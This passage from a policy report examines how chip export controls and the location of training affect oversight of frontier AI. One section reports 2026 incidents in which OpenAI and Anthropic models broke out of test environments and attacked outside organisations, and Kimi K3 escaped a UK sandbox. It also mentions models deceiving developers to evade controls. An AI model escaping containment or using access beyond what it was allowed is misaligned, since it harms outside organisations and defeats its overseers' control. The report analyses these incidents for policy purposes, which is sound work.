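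Government testing has also been irregular. In a Just Security opinion article, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then languished inside the government. The official also notes that K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from Britain's AI Security Institute, which has existed since 2023.

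### What Chinese developers publish

The Just Security article argues that American developers test their models rigorously and document them extensively, while Chinese developers do neither. The July assessment supports part of this. Z.ai published results for GLM-5.2's coding ability but, according to CAISI, none for its cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

Some Chinese AI developers have made safety commitments and published safety work, so it goes too far to say that oversight is weaker everywhere the computing goes. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which include publishing a framework for severe risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of safety commitments. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety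 organisation, published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to the version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

Chinese developers have mostly not turned their safety promises into routine practice. The large American developers usually publish safety test results when they release a leading model, and SB 53 now requires them to publish a report. Chinese rules do not require developers to publish these results. Developers file with the regulator, and the public does not see the filing. The Chinese government may therefore know more about a model's tests than outsiders can tell, although the tests it requires mainly concern content.

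### The 2026 incidents at American developers

Two of the most serious known failures of 2026 happened at companies that face more outside scrutiny than almost any others. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission wrote to both companies in October asking for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January.

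It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October. The Commission might point out that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". An agent attacking real businesses is arguably operating in those conditions, although neither company meant to run such a test.

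California's law has a similar weakness. It covers models that developers use internally, which is an advantage over the European law. But its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but generally not during a test designed to reveal that behaviour. If an agent hacked several companies and injured nobody, its developer could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report.

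Legal oversight in the best-regulated places is therefore weakest during training and internal testing, before release, and chip rules are most likely to move this same work elsewhere. A developer that leaves the United States or the EU to train a model abroad escapes less supervision than the length of these laws suggests, because most of the duties they impose begin after training or apply wherever the developer trains.

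Outsiders know about these incidents because the American companies disclosed them, whereas Chinese network operators must report serious cyber incidents to their own government, which need not tell anyone else. The incidents therefore don't show that American developers are less careful than Chinese ones. Chinese models can misbehave in the same way. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that K3 got onto the internet through a configuration error in a British test, but caused no direct harm. That case became public because the testers were outside China.

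### When the weights are public

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, according to Forkast, four days after the British and American governments published their findings about the model's safeguards. No authority had to approve the release, and none delayed it. Anyone with enough chips can now run the model in any country.

CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove any tendency to refuse requests that the developer built in. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The EU can require systemic-risk testing of an open-weight model and can order it off the market, but it cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

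The developers that the chip rules target often publish their weights, as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meituan have done with leading models. For these companies, the training location affects oversight only in the few months before release. The model's capability matters for longer, and it depends partly on how much compute the developer could get. If the controls delay or weaken Moonshot's next Kimi model, they could reduce misuse even if they make its training less visible. They would not have that effect if they only moved the same training run to another country, because the released weights would be the same.

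Public weights help outside testers, as the work on GLM-5.2 shows. A closed model that a Chinese company trained at home and used internally would be much harder for foreign governments to assess. Alibaba and ByteDance have large businesses of their own in which to use such models, so foreign governments may miss more there than at Moonshot.

### From China to Southeast Asia

If Moonshot trained its next model in Thailand instead of China, the Chinese government would keep most of its influence, because the company's managers, researchers and main market would still be in China and the finished service would still have to go through the filing process. But the government would need Thai help to inspect the machines or turn them off. It might also find it harder to follow what the company does during training, although the filing rules don't require developers to report that anyway.

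Thailand gains physical control of the site, but it has no programme for judging whether a training run is dangerous and no law that requires Moonshot to explain the run. The operator learns who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, but probably doesn't see the training data or the model.

The US government gains the most, because it can question the operator, follow the site in satellite images and customs records, and threaten the operator's supply of chips. That threat is weaker against an operator that doesn't need more chips.

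Moving training from China to rented machines in Southeast Asia therefore makes the work more visible to outsiders and slightly less accessible to Beijing, but gives no government a strong legal duty to make it safe. This is an improvement for anyone who mainly wants foreign governments to be able to find out about the work. It is less clearly an improvement for someone who expects China to regulate dangerous capabilities seriously and would rather have the machines within reach of its officials. Little in China's current rules supports that expectation for the training stage, but those rules could change quickly.

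A smuggled or Chinese-made cluster inside China has no foreign operator to question, so the November rule could reduce what outsiders know about Chinese training whenever such a cluster replaces a rented one in Johor.

### From the United States to the Gulf

OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi raises a different problem because the work would leave a country where the developer already has legal duties, though most of those duties would still apply. OpenAI would have to keep following its published safety plan under SB 53, report on new models and comply with the AI Act if it sells them in Europe. CAISI could test the models as it does now. The EU's requirement that developers protect a model from theft also covers physical infrastructure, so it would extend to the building in Abu Dhabi.

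American officials would lose direct access to the site. In Texas a judge can issue a search warrant, and the authorities can have a site shut down within hours. In Abu Dhabi they would need the Emirati government's cooperation or would have to pressure OpenAI at home. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but it may not help a local technician working for a foreign contractor much. The Emirati government would gain control over the site, and its security services might find it easier to copy a model's weights there than in Texas.

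More oversight would be lost if the developer changed along with the location. G42 signed the Seoul commitments and published its own frontier safety framework in 2025, but no UAE law requires it to keep to either. If G42 used the chips to train its own frontier model and sold it only in the Gulf and Asia, the AI Act would not apply, and California would find it very hard to enforce its law. The main outside constraint would be the conditions on the American chip licences. The US government could most easily add safety duties to those conditions while G42 was still waiting for tens of thousands more chips.

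## Forecasts and scenario models, and how they have fared

The AI Diffusion Framework never blocked a purchase, so most forecasts of its effects cannot be tested. But many also relied on claims about Chinese chip production, demand for data centres or American politics, which later events can help test. The scenarios that the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026 rely on similar claims about the years to 2030.

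### What supporters expected of the caps

In early 2025, supporters mostly expected the Framework to preserve the existing distribution of compute, not to bring chips back to the United States. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Heim (2025) treats compute as a means of shaping how AI spreads around the world. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from the same month, Heim pointed out that the shares of the world's compute in the United States and the top tier already exceeded the quotas for American cloud companies (50 and 75 percent respectively). The quotas would mainly have stopped rich middle-tier governments, such as those in the Gulf, from attracting a much larger share later.

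The Carnegie Endowment expected the rule to make large clusters harder for companies to plan in middle-tier countries and to encourage more building in the United States. It added that the rule made sense only if Washington also reformed permitting and energy policy.

The largest known clusters stayed in the United States, where each of the five largest sites had more than 750,000 H100-equivalents by October 2026. The caps did not cause this, because they never took effect. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (CSIS, 2025) shows that a middle-tier company with national validated end user status would have been limited to about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 270,000 a year later and 320,000 at the end of 2027. The Nusajaya campus in Malaysia had 584,000 by October 2026. If a middle-tier company owns those chips, the Framework would have ruled out more than half of them.

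It is less clear where those chips would have gone. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argued that many could not simply move to the West because it was short of data centres. If so, the caps would have reduced the world's total compute as well as concentrating it. Waits for new chips were long in late 2026, so someone would probably have bought the displaced chips, but only buyers with a powered data centre could have used them.

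Anthropic, in a 2025 comment supporting the Framework, predicted that delaying it would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Epoch AI's estimates do imply much more smuggling in 2025 than in 2024. But the shipments that prosecutors describe in most detail, in the Super Micro case, reached China in April and May 2025. Most companies did not have to comply with the Framework until 15 May, so it would have come too late to stop many of those shipments.

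US officials also expected China to fall behind as American hardware improved. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) called Nvidia's Blackwell chips the first major test of this theory, because they would dominate data centres outside China by 2026. That July, CNAS (2025) similarly forecast that the capability gap should widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. The evidence since then is mixed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the latest American models on benchmarks in 2026 but was well behind them in government tests of cyberattacks. These results are also a poor test of the theory, because it assumed Chinese developers would not have Blackwells, and they rented and smuggled some.

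### What critics expected

The strongest prediction came from an Oracle executive, Glueck (2024), who wrote in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that December that the proposal "guarantees" that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI projects to China. Oracle had a lot to lose. It was planning to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this would probably take the company over the limit of 7 percent of its compute in any one middle-tier country.

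Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that the quotas of 25 percent for the whole middle tier and 7 percent per country would lead each approved cloud company to concentrate on about three large markets, such as India and Brazil. Most of the other 150 or so countries would struggle to get chips and would respond by building supply chains outside US jurisdiction and forming closer technology ties with China.

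These forecasts required China to have chips to sell, and its supply does not depend on whether the caps applied. On the podcast, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said that nobody had found a data centre outside China with even 10,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips. Nearly two years later, Huawei's output is still less than 4 percent of Nvidia's and falls short of demand inside China. Glueck's prediction therefore looks wrong for 2025 and 2026. Beijing might still have exported a few chips to make a point. Goodrich suggested that it could use American H20s at home and send Chinese chips to some showcase projects abroad.

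The longer-term prediction has not yet been confirmed or refuted. Brookings named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as countries that could find other sources of compute. The UAE has since taken American chips under licence. Critics can attribute its decision to stay with the United States to the removal of the caps, while officials can attribute it to the lack of a good alternative. Heim thought the policy was most likely to fail if officials assumed that China's inability to fill the gap would last.

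CSIS was less worried about countries switching to Huawei than about a "Third Way", in which middle-tier states would gradually build their own modest AI industries, often on Chinese open-weight models. Those models have spread even without the caps. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform. A country can therefore depend on American hardware while using models whose training American officials know little about.

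### Malaysia and the predictions about stranded data centres

CSIS expected caps to hit Malaysia hardest, but only its forecast of growth without caps can be tested. In that case, it expected Malaysian capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, including 415 megawatts that DayOne would add by 2026, much of it for ByteDance. DayOne's Nusajaya campus alone had reached 473 megawatts by late November 2026, so the growth forecast has held up well so far.

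The second part of the forecast was that the caps would leave new data centres half empty. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, likewise predicted "stranded capacity" in Malaysia and the end of many governments' plans for national AI systems. According to CSIS, data-centre owners borrow heavily and need rent to repay their loans, so an owner that couldn't get enough chips would lease the building to an American cloud company that could fill it. Over time, the country would become dependent on American providers. Australia, which had good access to chips and about 3 gigawatts of capacity planned, would receive some of the displaced projects.

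Without caps there was no displacement, so the lack of a major publicly known AI cluster in Australia doesn't count against the forecast. The November 2026 rule now offers a partial test, because CSIS had expected the caps to hurt four of the five countries the rule lists (all but Thailand). Early reports that Asian data centres with Chinese tenants are looking for American customers fit the leasing mechanism CSIS described. Brazil is a good test of the Brookings prediction because Brookings named it as a country that could turn elsewhere. A large Brazilian order for Chinese chips would support the critics, though it may not come until Huawei has chips to spare.

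### Predicting American policy

Forecasters often had more trouble predicting politics than technology. CSIS thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would keep and expand the Framework, but the administration dropped it about three months later.

The law firm Steptoe then predicted that a delayed replacement, or one based on deals with individual governments, would fragment enforcement and make diversion to China easier. The delay seems to have mattered more than the deals. Most of the large alleged diversions went through Southeast Asian countries that faced no licence requirement, rather than the Gulf states that had negotiated agreements.

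In *Silent Saboteurs*, Rhodium Group expected controls to shift towards access to compute, including rules on who may use cloud services. That happened 21 months later, when the US restricted data centres that serve Chinese companies. Heim had noted on the podcast that the Framework did not cover remote access. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle*, summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that Malaysian data centres became a key source of Nvidia compute for leading Chinese developers.

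### Rhodium's two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. The Chinese total depends on remote access, smuggling, licensed H200 sales and China's own chip production.

On the transactional path, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big US cloud providers. On the strict path, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium then varies how quickly Chinese chip production grows. The figures in brackets give each result as Chinese compute per 100 units in the United States.

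| Path | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | US lead in 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (14) | 5 times (20) | 3 times (33) |
| Strict | 12 times (8) | 17 times (6) | 5 times (20) |

Under strict enforcement, the US lead over China in computing power is forecast to double from 6 to 12 times in 2027. The starting figure is plausible, since Epoch AI's figures show the United States hosting 72 percent of the world's compute and Chinese companies having access to about 13 percent, a ratio of 5.5.

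Access to American chips drives the 2027 results, because Chinese factories can't expand much in a year. The strict path leaves Chinese firms with 8 units instead of 14, a cut of about 40 percent if US compute is the same on both paths. This is close to the share of China's compute that Erich Grunewald estimates comes from smuggled and remotely used chips, which is almost half. The result also depends on enforcement working. If leakage let Chinese firms keep 4 of the lost units, the American lead would be about 8 to 1 instead of 12 to 1.

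The American lead could double without China losing any compute. If the American stock doubled in a year and China's stayed the same, the ratio between them would double. The American stock could grow that fast, since Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is about as large as the world's stock at the end of 2025.

By 2030 Chinese chip production matters about as much as American policy. Moving from weak to strong chip growth on either path adds 13 or 14 units to the Chinese total, as does moving from the strict path to the transactional one. This again assumes the same US total in every case. Strong growth would be a big change from Huawei's present output. In a 2026 statement published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best and said the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, which points towards the weak case. Feith's 17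 compares single chips, so its match with Rhodium's 17 is a coincidence.

Much of the dispute over the controls is about whether their strictness affects how fast China's chip production grows. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's progress towards self-reliance. If they are right, the realistic choice is between the transactional path with weak chip growth and the strict path with strong growth. The American lead in 2030 would then be 5 times on either path, and strict enforcement would have gained only a few years. If Beijing would push just as hard for self-reliance regardless of the controls, the strict path leaves the United States further ahead at either rate of chip growth. Beijing's reluctance to let companies import H200s is some evidence for the second view.

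How much a few years matter depends on how quickly recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI, takes effect. Rhodium describes a group, including Anthropic, that thinks it could soon give the leader a decisive advantage. For that group, the 12-fold lead in 2027 matters most. People who expect slower effects have more reason to look at 2030.

Rhodium thinks a "muddled path" between the two is most likely, because of fears of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House, but it gives no ratio for that path. Nanos and colleagues, writing two days later, are more confident that policy has changed, arguing that "the status quo is not coming back" even though Huang has returned to Nvidia.

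### The same lead with different oversight

Rhodium's ratios measure how much compute Chinese firms can use, not how well anyone supervises it. Two of its cases show the same fivefold lead in 2030 but would be very different for oversight.

On the transactional path with weak chip growth, Chinese firms have 20 units, about 14 of which come from access to American chips that the strict path would remove. They would rent much of that from American cloud companies, which would know who their customers were and could cut them off. Some would be H200s inside China, where American companies would have far less control. On the strict path with strong chip growth, Chinese firms also have 20 units, but about 14 come from the additional Chinese chip production, which American licence conditions would not cover.

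If renting from an American provider counted as strong oversight, the transactional path could leave almost as little Chinese compute under weak oversight as the strict path with weak chip growth. Such renting probably shouldn't count at present, because the United States never finalized its 2024 proposal to make cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. The oversight argument for the transactional path depends on such a rule.

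If the chips that the American providers rented to Chinese customers were in US data centres, they would count both in the US total and as compute available to China. The lead would then overstate how much compute American developers had for themselves.

The ratio could affect oversight indirectly. Rhodium describes the argument that the United States can slow its own frontier development only if China slows down too. On this view, a 12-fold lead would give American developers time for more testing, so the strict path could improve oversight at home while reducing what outsiders know about training in China. The scenarios don't model whether developers would use the time that way.

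Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an earlier Rhodium report with scenarios for 2035, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but level with China in AI models. A developer with a small share of the world's compute can still produce a model that needs close supervision.

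### Forecasts of rented and concentrated compute

*Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, relays a forecast reported by the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign clouds would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

The article appeared on 26 October, three weeks before BIS announced the remote-access rule. The rule may well prevent the forecast from coming true, so the forecast is useful as a rough baseline for what would have happened without the rule. The expected increase of 1.8 million is about twice Huawei's whole output for 2026. If remote access stops growing, Chinese-made chips are therefore unlikely to replace all of the expected increase by the end of 2027. Smuggling and BIS-licensed rentals could each replace some of it.

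In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis (2026) predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable compute because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. High prices would then push out smaller renters, including Chinese ones, much as a control does, which would make the effect of the tiers harder to see.

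If that happens, the share of frontier compute held by developers with legal safety duties could rise sharply by 2028 even without export controls. A researcher who compared 2028 with 2025 might wrongly credit the tiers for the increase. The forecast also describes who controls the chips rather than where they are, and both companies could rent chips in Malaysia or the Gulf.
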